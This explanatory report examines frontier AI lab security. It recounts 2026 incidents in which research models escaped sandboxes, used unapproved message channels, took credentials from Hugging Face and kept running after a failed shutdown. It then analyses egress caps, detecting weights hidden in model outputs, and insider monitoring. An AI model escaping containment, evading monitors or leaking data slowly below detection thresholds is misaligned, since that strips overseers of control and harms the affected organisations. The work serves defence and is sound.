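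Existing monitors did not cover these evaluations either. OpenAI already used automated systems to read its models' reasoning traces (their chain of thought) in many frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, which it had considered the riskiest work. The company now believes that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this sort of behaviour after studying the incident, and testing a monitor on events its designers already know about tends to overstate how well it works.

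OpenAI's staff did see warning signs while the problem was growing.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unapproved message channel, and some forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the security response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
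| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after an internal service failed | Staff rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials | Staff stopped the evaluations, and the next day linked them to Hugging Face |

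More than seven weeks passed between the first warning sign and the alert that led to an effective response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the June decision to let the evaluation continue. The responders had already traced the activity to the agents, so better software might not have changed that decision. They lacked a clear rule for when strange behaviour by a model counts as a security emergency.

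OpenAI's accounts describe the loss of data, code and credentials from Hugging Face, but they do not report that the models took any weights. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The models also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. That cluster supported the virtual machines in which agents work, but a lab can keep weights on other servers, so a model that escapes its sandbox does not automatically gain access to its own weights.

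The clean-up still involved the weights. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with this family of research models and locked down their weights. Six days later it found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. It then moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing their encryption keys. The late discovery is a small example of the forgotten-copy problem, and it happened during an emergency, when the whole company was looking for these models.

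Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the incident looks. However, the company had outside help from the security firm CrowdStrike, which checked key findings, and from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

Two other episodes help show how widely the July lessons apply. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached the public internet and sent queries to a chatbot, a month after the company had announced stronger isolation. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real outside systems in May during tests by the same evaluation company, Irregular.

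### What OpenAI changed between August and November

OpenAI's August measures require untrusted code, including code written by a model, to run in stronger sandboxes based on virtual machines, which separate it from the underlying computer. The company also put independent sets of network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster, designed so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

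Monitoring also expanded. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires it during all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) and all evaluations in which the model uses tools. For Astra, the model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, it requires monitoring whenever the model is used with tools. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes how small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use.

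OpenAI now expects the people who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, when the evaluation continued because nobody had decided to stop it. This reversal may matter more than the exact time limit. The rule will only work if false alarms are rare enough that researchers don't start pressing the responders to clear them quickly.

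An agent can also do a lot in 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring first flagging a concern, so nearly an hour could pass before anyone stops the agent. Copying a one-terabyte file takes about two and a quarter hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but only about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. Under the rule, staff could therefore interrupt a slow theft of weights, but a fast one could finish before they acted.

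The September escape tested how these parts worked together, and showed that detection is of limited use if nothing stops the model afterwards. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the work was safe enough to run, assumed that the model would have no access to the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to reach it. The first assumption proved false. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) recounts that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

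OpenAI paused its most capable models again and built a better way to stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too, which should prevent a repeat of September's silent failure. The 35 seconds don't include the time that people or monitors take to reach the decision. Halting a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop a program that the agent has already started, such as a file transfer.

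In late September, OpenAI also proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a goal the company hasn't reached yet. This admission is sensible after an incident in which a safety case rested on a false assumption.

Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI had ended live internet access in frontier training by late October. A complete ban is simpler than deciding which tasks should have a connection, and it is easier to check because any contact with the live internet is a violation. However, the ban does not cover staff use of the models after training, so engineers' agents will still read whatever outsiders publish.

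### A badly run environment, or a problem for every lab?

One reading of the events of 2026 is that OpenAI ran its research environment badly. It left out safeguards it already used in its products, did not monitor some of its riskiest tests, and did not act on weeks of warnings. Another lab with the same models, full monitoring and a clear rule for stopping might have had a minor incident in May instead of a serious one in July.

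The vendor incidents also fit this reading. OpenAI attributed its incident to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The test systems had live internet access, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. Constantin points out that four labs separately losing control of their models would be evidence about capability, whereas one misconfigured test environment is evidence about how labs manage suppliers. Irregular confirmed that all four cases were part of one issue, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence, not four.

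The alternative is that any research environment will eventually fail against models this capable. The best evidence for this comes from early July, when OpenAI's staff found that the models had compromised an internal service. The staff rebuilt the service and blocked the known weaknesses, but within about two days the models had regained internet access by using flaws that the software's maker did not know about. Another lab running the same software would have had the same flaws, however careful its staff were.

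More evidence of this kind came in the autumn. Kahn judged from the September escape that OpenAI's August improvements had been insufficient. Before resuming frontier training, the company had its strongest models attack the new, offline environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. By then OpenAI had spent months on the problem, with far more money and expertise than most organisations have. However, such tests are meant to find weaknesses before training resumes, and a more thorough test might have caught the gap in network restrictions that led to the September escape.

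A calculation with invented numbers shows why both readings can be partly right. Suppose a model must get through three layers of protection, each of which fails in 1% of attempts, and the failures are independent. Then one attempt in a million succeeds, and 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of an escape. Now suppose a shared service offers a way around two of the layers. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, and with 10,000 attempts an escape is practically certain. A lab can choose how many services its sandboxes share and how soon it stops a run that is probing them, but not whether the software it buys contains unknown flaws. Real attempts also aren't independent, because a flaw that one agent finds stays open to the rest until someone fixes it.

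OpenAI's own management explains most of the delay, and therefore much of the damage, but it explains the escapes less well. Other labs' sandboxes would probably also fail sometimes against comparable models, though almost all the direct evidence comes from one company. The lack of similar reports from other labs' own environments is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI took weeks to understand what was happening in its own, and Kahn reports that it has acknowledged dozens more incidents since disclosing its role in the attack on Hugging Face.

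When protecting model weights, it is safer to assume that a sandbox will sometimes fail. A lab that assumes this would store weights on systems that an agent can't administer even after taking over the surrounding cluster, and would not let an agent's session inherit a researcher's permission to read a checkpoint. These precautions don't depend on predicting how the next escape will happen, and they also help against an outsider who takes control of an agent.

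## Can limits on outgoing traffic keep weights inside?

If a sandbox fails or a staff account is compromised, a lab can still try to keep the weights inside its network with egress controls, which limit outgoing traffic by destination, volume or content. Volume limits suit weights unusually well because the files are so large. Allowing only a little data out each second can stretch a theft from hours to weeks, which gives the lab's security team time to notice.

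### How long a theft takes

The calculation is simple:

time = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Two bytes each is also common, and doubles the times below.

| Cap on outgoing traffic | Time to send 1 TB | Total that can leave in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s (a billion bits per second) | 2.2 hours | 10.8 TB |
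| 10 Mbit/s (10 million bits per second) | 9.3 days | 108 GB |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 10.8 GB |

A cap only slows a theft, so its value depends on how quickly the lab reacts. If staff stop a theft within an hour, a 10 Mbit/s cap lets out 4.5 GB, less than half a percent of the file. If they take a month, the thief could copy the file three times. For one copy to take a year, the cap would have to be about 0.25 Mbit/s.

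The cap also makes a theft easier to notice, because a thief who uses the whole allowance slows down everyone else's transfers, and people complain. But the cap has to cover the whole network. If a lab allows each of 1,000 machines 1 Mbit/s, a thief who controls all of them can send 1 Gbit/s and finish in 2.2 hours.

### Why caps suit production better than research

Servers that answer customers mostly send text, which is tiny compared with weights. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs only 0.32 Mbit/s. If outgoing traffic were capped at that rate, customers would not notice, and one terabyte would take 289 days to leave. Models that return images or video need a higher cap.

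A large service sends out a lot of text in total. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service that sends about a terabyte of text a day, as much data as the weights of a one-terabyte model. A cap on outgoing traffic can therefore block every other kind of bulk transfer from production, but it can't do much about data hidden in the model's answers.

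Research traffic is much harder to cap. Teams copy datasets, checkpoints and logs between data centres all the time. Suppose a training run saves a one-terabyte checkpoint every three hours and backs up each one at another site. The backups alone would average about 740 Mbit/s, and any cap that allowed them would also let a thief take the model in three hours. Under a 10 Mbit/s cap, moving a single checkpoint would take more than nine days.

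### Separate zones

The usual remedy is to divide the network into zones. The lab puts the clusters and storage that hold weights in one zone, allows bulk transfers between sites inside it, and tightly caps the traffic leaving it. Researchers' laptops, office systems and the internet are outside the zone. The cap doesn't apply to incoming traffic, so datasets can still come in at full speed.

Researchers can then move only a limited amount of data out through the edge. If 300 people share 10 Mbit/s, each can take out about 360 MB a day, which is plenty for code, charts and error messages. At 1 Mbit/s, the share falls to 36 MB. Neither is enough for someone who wants to study large recordings of a model's internal activity on their own workstation, so the lab has to provide good tools for doing that work inside the zone, or people will ask for exceptions.

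Some bulk transfers out of the environment are legitimate. When a lab releases a model, it has to copy the weights to production servers, perhaps in another company's cloud. These transfers are rare enough that the lab can send them through a separate gate that has a fixed destination and requires two people to approve each transfer.

A zone becomes harder to defend as it grows, because one site with an unguarded internet connection defeats the cap on outgoing traffic for all the others. This is a problem for labs that are adding data centres quickly. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects its attack surface to grow as new computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security.

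### Allowlists, caps and disconnection

A lab can also limit where traffic goes, or cut the connection altogether.

| Limit | What it blocks | What can still leave | Main burden on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination allowlist | Traffic to any address the lab hasn't approved | Any amount of data, to an approved address | Asking for each new site or service |
| Volume cap | Fast bulk transfers to any address | Small files, and large ones sent slowly | Waiting, or asking for an exception, to move large files out |
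| Full disconnection | All network traffic to the outside | Whatever people carry out | Keeping local copies of software, data and documentation |

An allowlist and a cap each cover some of the other's gaps. The allowlist forces a thief to find an approved destination that will pass the data on, and the cap limits how fast the data can get there. Disconnection is the strongest of the three. It suits a training run that already has everything it needs, but not engineers who read documentation and install software all day.

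OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the network for its research supercomputers blocked outgoing traffic by default, except to an allowlist of specific internet addresses. To keep the list short, OpenAI used private links, which connect to a cloud provider's services without crossing the public internet. It also used private links to connect to the storage that held research weights. OpenAI did not mention a cap on the volume of outgoing traffic, but it may have had one, since it deliberately withheld details of how it detected intrusions.

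OpenAI named egress controls among its basic defences in its December 2025 account of its cybersecurity safeguards. Seven months later, during the Hugging Face incident, its models compromised an internal service and then reached the internet. An allowlist therefore also depends on the security of every internal machine that has its own route to the internet.

After that incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads still had to move to more secure systems. By late October, frontier training was running in OpenAI's new offline environment.

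Anthropic started by limiting the volume of outgoing data. In May 2025 it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a stricter set of safeguards for more dangerous models, and listed egress bandwidth controls among the new security measures. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the limits were meant to prevent theft of the entire weights, a narrower goal than preventing every leak. Anthropic said then that it expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. The limits in force at the time were presumably looser.

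Anthropic later described the limits more modestly. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says that they make large-scale theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". The August report still lists them among ten main controls. The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out, and doesn't identify which six, so it is unclear whether the bandwidth limits are among them.

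At the end of August, Anthropic reported that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, a policy like the one OpenAI described in 2024. The change came from a security effort that began in April. Going by its own reports, Anthropic now has both kinds of limit. Neither company has published a bandwidth figure, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

Any of these limits can also fail if someone misconfigures it, as with the open internet connection at Anthropic's outside evaluator. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and needed several.

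### What a cap does not stop

A thief may not need to send the whole file. Engineers often shrink models to four bits per parameter with a modest loss of quality, which would halve the one-terabyte model. RAND more cautiously advises assuming that a thief might need only a tenth of the data, which would reduce the transfer time at 10 Mbit/s from 9.3 days to 22 hours. At the same rate, a thief could send a smaller, 10 GB model in 2.2 hours.

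Caps on outgoing traffic do almost nothing to protect research knowledge or credentials. A 10 MB folder of training code takes 8 seconds to send at 10 Mbit/s, and a password takes far less than a second.

A patient thief can stay well below the limit. Using a tenth of a 10 Mbit/s allowance, stealing one terabyte takes 93 days, and RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the model may no longer be valuable by the time such a slow theft finishes. That is probably true for a commercial rival, who wants to be at the leading edge. But a version without refusals could help someone do harm long after better models exist.

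Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying weights out on a drive. A fast pocket-sized drive can record one terabyte in about 17 minutes. A lab that relies on caps therefore also has to control who can plug devices into machines that hold weights and who can remove disks from its data centres.

Approved destinations may be the hardest problem, because a lab can't function without some of them. An allowlist that approves a cloud provider's entire storage service may also cover other customers' accounts, including a thief's. Anthropic addresses this with a separate control that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. Code-hosting sites, messaging services and vendors' systems pose the same problem. The lab needs to check which account receives the data as well as which company runs the server.

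### Weights hidden in a model's answers

Even a well-guarded inference server has to send answers. An intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of answers that look ordinary to customers, and an accomplice could then extract them. Hiding data this way is called steganography.

Rinberg and colleagues propose to catch this by running the model again. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose the same tokens. Their system works in three steps:

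1. The server that passes answers to customers logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated verification server reruns a random sample of them on a trusted copy of the model.
3. Software scores how plausible each token was, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

The two runs never match perfectly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently without any tampering. A thief can use these tokens to smuggle out a small amount of data. If the verifier would accept *k* different tokens at some position, the thief can send at most log₂ *k* bits there, which is one bit for two acceptable tokens and none for a single one. Adding up these amounts gives an upper limit on the leak, whatever method the thief uses.

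The team tested four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and generating answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the check cut the information a thief could send to less than 0.5% of the maximum. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily text would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

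The 200-fold figure probably overstates the benefit against a careful thief. Its baseline appears to be a server that can fill its whole output with stolen data, which would look like gibberish. A thief who has to write readable answers is much slower to begin with. On the other hand, the 0.5% is a ceiling, and the researchers expect real leaks to be much smaller. They give the false-alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a difference that would matter a great deal to a team investigating the alarms.

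The check need not take much compute, because a model can read a finished answer in one pass, typically three to five times more efficiently than it can write one, and the lab can check a small sample. A terabyte of text a day, at 2 KB per message, is 500 million messages. If 1% of them carry stolen data, checking one message in 1,000 would cover about 5,000 of those each day.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that an intruder can't alter the logs, predict which answers the lab will check, or break into the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude physical theft, uploads through a developer's laptop, and side channels, such as information hidden in the timing of replies. Protecting the verification server may be the hardest condition to meet, because an intruder skilled enough to take over the inference servers might take over that one too. The researchers suggest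 keeping it almost entirely disconnected, which is feasible because it doesn't have to answer customers quickly.

They left open how to combine many slightly suspicious tokens into a decision to raise the alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, fill that gap with a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every response. The monitor looks for mismatches that rounding differences would rarely explain. If honest responses contain one with probability *q*, each response multiplies the score by

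1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. With *q* = 0.1 and λ = 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a clean response halves it. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If hidden data raises the share of responses with a mismatch to 50%, the score passes 200 after about 11 responses. The real monitor averages seven such scores and raises the alarm at 200. With the settings in the paper, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that honest traffic stays like the traffic used to calibrate it.

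The researchers tested the monitor on four open models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses per model. When the intruder didn't know the seeds, the monitor caught the theft in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. It never raised a false alarm. The streams resampled a much smaller set of responses, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would be.

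An intruder who knows the seeds can leak more slowly and is harder to catch. The monitor caught every stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token on one Qwen3 model, but none that leaked 0.030 on another, because the second model's outputs differed more often between honest runs, which made leaks harder to detect.

In the same tests, an alarm based on the 2025 scoring rule missed every theft by an intruder without the seeds and went off on nearly all the honest streams. The comparison is a little unfair, because the alarm went off at the first token the rule classed as dangerous, a policy Rinberg and colleagues never proposed. Still, the results show that a score for single tokens isn't yet a usable alarm.

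Failing to detect a slow leak matters less for weights than for smaller secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a service that sends a terabyte of text a day would take about three years to leak a one-terabyte model. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, which a model can produce in a few long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not prevent thefts of this kind.

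Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers, but Anthropic's list of ten controls doesn't include checks of this sort. If labs adopt these checks, production is the natural place to start. The monitor needs recalibrating when the model or the software that runs it changes, and possibly when people start sending different kinds of prompts. In a research environment, all of these can change within a week. Some research endpoints also return logits or activations with the text, and a check on the choice of tokens would not cover data hidden in those numbers.

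## Can monitoring catch an insider who copies weights or research?

A cap on outgoing traffic gives a lab time to notice a theft, but the lab still needs monitoring to detect it. Monitoring has a fair chance of catching an insider who opens weights they have no reason to use, or who moves terabytes of data to a new place. It is much less likely to catch someone who copies documents from their own project a few pages at a time. A Google engineer did this for almost a year, and Google found out only months after he stopped.

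### What data loss prevention can recognize

Data loss prevention (DLP) software detects or blocks sensitive data leaving approved systems. Some DLP rules block documents from leaving if their owner or an automatic scanner has labeled them confidential. Content matching searches the file itself for a project's code name, the typical format of a password, or fingerprints, which are short codes computed from passages of known secret documents. Device and upload controls run on the employee's laptop, where they can block USB drives and log or stop uploads to personal storage accounts.

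A label is attached to a file, so it may not follow text that someone copies into a new document. Content matching is meant to catch such copies. It works fairly well for contracts and customer lists, but badly for most of what an AI lab wants to protect.

A weight file is a long list of numbers, with no words to search for. A lab can fingerprint the file, but an insider can change nearly all of the data by storing the model at lower precision, or hide it completely with encryption. The file's size is much harder to disguise. It therefore makes more sense to monitor who reads the weights in storage, and how much they read, than to try to recognize the weights as they leave.

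Copied code is hard to detect because the secret part may be very short. If the software fingerprints every run of 50 words, it can't match a shorter excerpt, and renaming a few variables prevents it from matching a longer one. Fingerprinting every run of ten words would catch more, but it would also flag a lot of harmless code, because a lab's programs share many lines with public libraries and researchers often paste snippets into chats and bug reports.

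Data loss prevention (DLP) software cannot detect ideas that an employee remembers or reads off a colleague's screen, because they never pass through it. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence and other non-cyber routes to research insights as highly feasible for every category of attacker. A lab can limit how much any one person knows by dividing research into compartments.

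### How unusual behaviour becomes an alert

Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal activity, so it doesn't need to recognize the data. The signals can be simple. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Google engineer Linwei Ding, Google collected the times and places of badge scans, the network addresses of logins and records of two-factor authentication. If an account logged in from one place while its owner's badge opened a door somewhere else, the security team got an alert.

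Monitoring can compare a person's behaviour with their own past or with what their colleagues do. Comparing people with their own past doesn't help with new employees, and it raises false alarms when someone changes jobs. Google's Facade system, in use since 2018, mostly compares people with their colleagues. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the system in unusual detail.

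Facade uses logs of who opened which documents, database tables and internal web services. It represents each resource by its past users, and each employee by job type, length of service and colleagues. It infers who an employee's colleagues are from shared meetings, code reviews, managers and cost centres. A neural network then scores how poorly the employee and the resource match.

Google had too few real attacks to train on, so the developers made artificial ones by pairing one employee's actions with another employee's profile. If Alice opened a chip design and Bob opened a sales forecast, the training data also includes Alice opening the forecast and Bob opening the design. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under certain simplifying conditions, a model trained this way ranks events by their lift:

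lift = P(action given this kind of person) ÷ P(action)

Suppose one in 10,000 document openings at the company involves a certain chip design. Among chip engineers, the figure is one in 100, so the lift is 100 and the event looks normal. Among advertising staff, it is one in 10 million, so the lift is 0.001 and the event looks suspicious. Opening a rarely used document therefore doesn't look suspicious if the person's group opens it more often than the company as a whole does.

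The scores become alerts in several steps:

1. The system scores each access.
2. It discards high-scoring events if several people with similar colleagues did much the same thing, since they probably had a shared business reason.
3. It groups each person's actions over the past week by similarity and adds up the highest score from each group. A hundred visits to one odd page therefore count about as much as one visit, while visits to five unrelated odd pages count for more.
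4. Each day, analysts investigate the highest-ranked people, skipping anyone they investigated in the past seven days.

The second step assumes that insiders rarely work together, an assumption that multi-party authorization also makes.

To test Facade, Google asked 15 employees to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some looked for AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. The volunteers generated 980 attack-related events among the ordinary activity of more than 100,000 staff. If analysts could do ten investigations a day, Facade would have flagged three or four of the 15 for them to investigate. Simpler ways of combining the scores needed orders of magnitude more investigations a day to find as many.

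That is impressive for such a small budget, but most of the attackers would have escaped. Ten investigations a day for two weeks is about 140, so only 2–3% of them would have reached an attacker, even with 15 attackers active at once. The test also assumed that analysts always recognize an attacker when they investigate one. The volunteers deliberately went outside their own areas, which is the behaviour Facade is designed to detect. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade is unsuitable for catching a rogue employee who opens sensitive files related to their own work, and that Google relies on other defences for that.

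### Why machine learning research is hard to model

Much of a researcher's ordinary work would look like theft in another department. Researchers routinely transfer large checkpoints, and their jobs start at three in the morning, when chips become free. They may then log in to see why a job has crashed. A rule against large transfers or late-night logins would mostly catch people doing legitimate work.

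A system that relies on history also has trouble with new tools and files. Facade ignores the first access to any resource because nobody has used it before, so it would ignore the first access to each new checkpoint from a training run. It doesn't distinguish between viewing, running and sharing a file. Its developers haven't worked out how to represent one-off commands typed at a command line, where a lot of machine learning work happens.

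However, constant change may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Facade worked about as well in its most useful range when its training data was a year old, despite the reorganisations and new projects at Google in between. A person's colleagues are a more stable guide to normal access than their tools. But researchers on the same team have nearly the same colleagues, so if one opens the team's checkpoint to steal it, the access looks normal.

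Facade doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents, which have no meetings or managers. Some service accounts should be easy to watch by simpler means. An inference server should read only the weights it serves, so any other read by its account is worth checking. An account that runs a whole team's experiments is much harder to watch, and an agent working under a researcher's login makes the activity on her account less regular too.

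### What the standard test data leaves out

Few academics can get a company's internal logs, so many use Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Insider Threat dataset, a synthetic record of an imaginary company. One version covers 2,000 employees and 79.9 million activities, of which 10,306 are abnormal, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). Those abnormal activities belong to 99 people, so about one employee in 20 is malicious, probably a far higher share than at a real lab.

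*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) used a smaller version of CERT, with 1,000 employees, to test a system that combined evidence from users' behaviour, their email and the order of their actions. The system produced 6.32 false positives a day, compared with 79.72 for a simpler system of rules and thresholds. The study wrongly describes CERT as a real company's dataset. Even if the same rate held for real staff, an organisation the size of Google would have more than 600 false positives a day.

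Good results on the CERT dataset probably wouldn't carry over to an AI lab. CERT simulates innocent behaviour by random sampling, and Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real employees are far more varied, so tests on CERT may underestimate false alarms. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a rival synthetic dataset, lists other gaps. CERT includes logins, emails, web visits, file access and device use, but no workplace chat, project tickets or descriptions of code changes. It also leaves out social engineering and thefts in which someone gathers the data in stages before removing it. Because CERT imitates an office in 2010 and 2011, it can't test whether a detector would distinguish the theft of a checkpoint from a routine backup.

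### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when thefts are rare. Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff who each work 250 days a year, which makes 500,000 person-days. The detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent person-days and catches 90% of malicious ones, and one day in the year is malicious. The lab should expect about 500 false alerts and 0.9 genuine ones, so the chance that a given alert is genuine is

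0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 500) ≈ 0.2%

The assumed false-alarm rate is neither especially high nor low. The 2026 CERT result implies false alarms on roughly 0.6% of person-days, if each false positive is one person on one day, while Facade's ten investigations a day cover at most 0.01% of Google's staff.

Narrowing monitoring to weight storage helps a great deal. The table uses the earlier example of a lab where 60 people can reach the weights. In the last row, all 60 have time-limited permissions, each active on 20 days a year. In every row, the one malicious day is assumed to be among the days monitored.

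| What the lab watches | Person-days a year | False alerts at 0.1% | Chance that an alert is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 staff | 500,000 | 500 | 0.2% |
| The 60 people who can reach the weights | 15,000 | 15 | 5.7% |
| Those 60, on days when their permission is open | 1,200 | 1.2 | 43% |

These figures make the narrow watch look somewhat better than it is, because work near the weights is irregular and the false-alarm rate there may be higher. If that rate is 1%, the chances in the last two rows fall to 0.6% and 7%. Thefts may also be much rarer than one a year. If one happens every ten years, the 5.7% also falls to about 0.6%. Still, a lab can thoroughly investigate 15 alerts a year, and probably 150.

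A small team could handle five hundred false alerts a year, which is only two per working day. The greater danger is that analysts who have heard hundreds of innocent explanations will believe the next one too easily.

The number of alerts also depends on whether the rate applies to person-days or logged events. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that a 0.1% rate applied to 10 million logged events a day means 10,000 alerts a day. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) therefore favours measures based on precision, the share of alerts that are genuine. Many CERT studies instead report recall, the share of attacks caught, or a score that can look excellent even when nearly every alert is false.

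### What exposed two engineers

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the indictment, he began uploading files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022, and this series of uploads ended on 2 May 2023. He took more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips, the network hardware that connects them and the software that manages thousands of them at once. None of the seven categories of trade secret in the case included model weights.

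Google had data loss prevention (DLP) software and logged employees' file transfers. Ding copied the text into a notes application on his work laptop and uploaded it as new PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. His job gave him legitimate access to the material. Facade was running at Google throughout, but it has an acknowledged blind spot for engineers reading documents about their own work.

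On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads or the two Chinese companies he was involved with, one of which he had founded. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as chief executive of the company he founded at an investor conference in Beijing. Google suspended his access and searched his network history only after learning this, and it found the earlier uploads, some of them 19 months old. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was abroad.

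Google's monitoring produced a useful alert in early December, and its logs held evidence of the earlier copying. A search of those logs on 8 December could have revealed that copying three weeks sooner. The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A more careful insider might have avoided the December alert.

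A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). By October, Ding was appealing and the State Department had sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

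xAI's monitoring worked faster, on the company's own account. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, of copying confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. Li had worked across the whole of xAI's technology and had accepted a job at OpenAI. He resigned on 28 July and, on 1 August, signed a certificate that he had returned everything. xAI found the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent data theft.

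The complaint alleges that Li took "cutting-edge AI technologies", renamed and compressed the files, deleted logs, and later admitted taking the material, in writing and with his lawyer present. These are one side's allegations, but they illustrate the limits of detecting a theft 17 days later. By then Li had left the company, and xAI says he changed the password to the main storage account on the day it confronted him, which locked out its investigators.

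xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that the judge dismissed the case twice, the second time without permission to try again. She regarded asking a candidate about past projects as a routine part of hiring. A lab can sue over copied files, but it will find it much harder to stop a rival from benefiting from what a new employee remembers.

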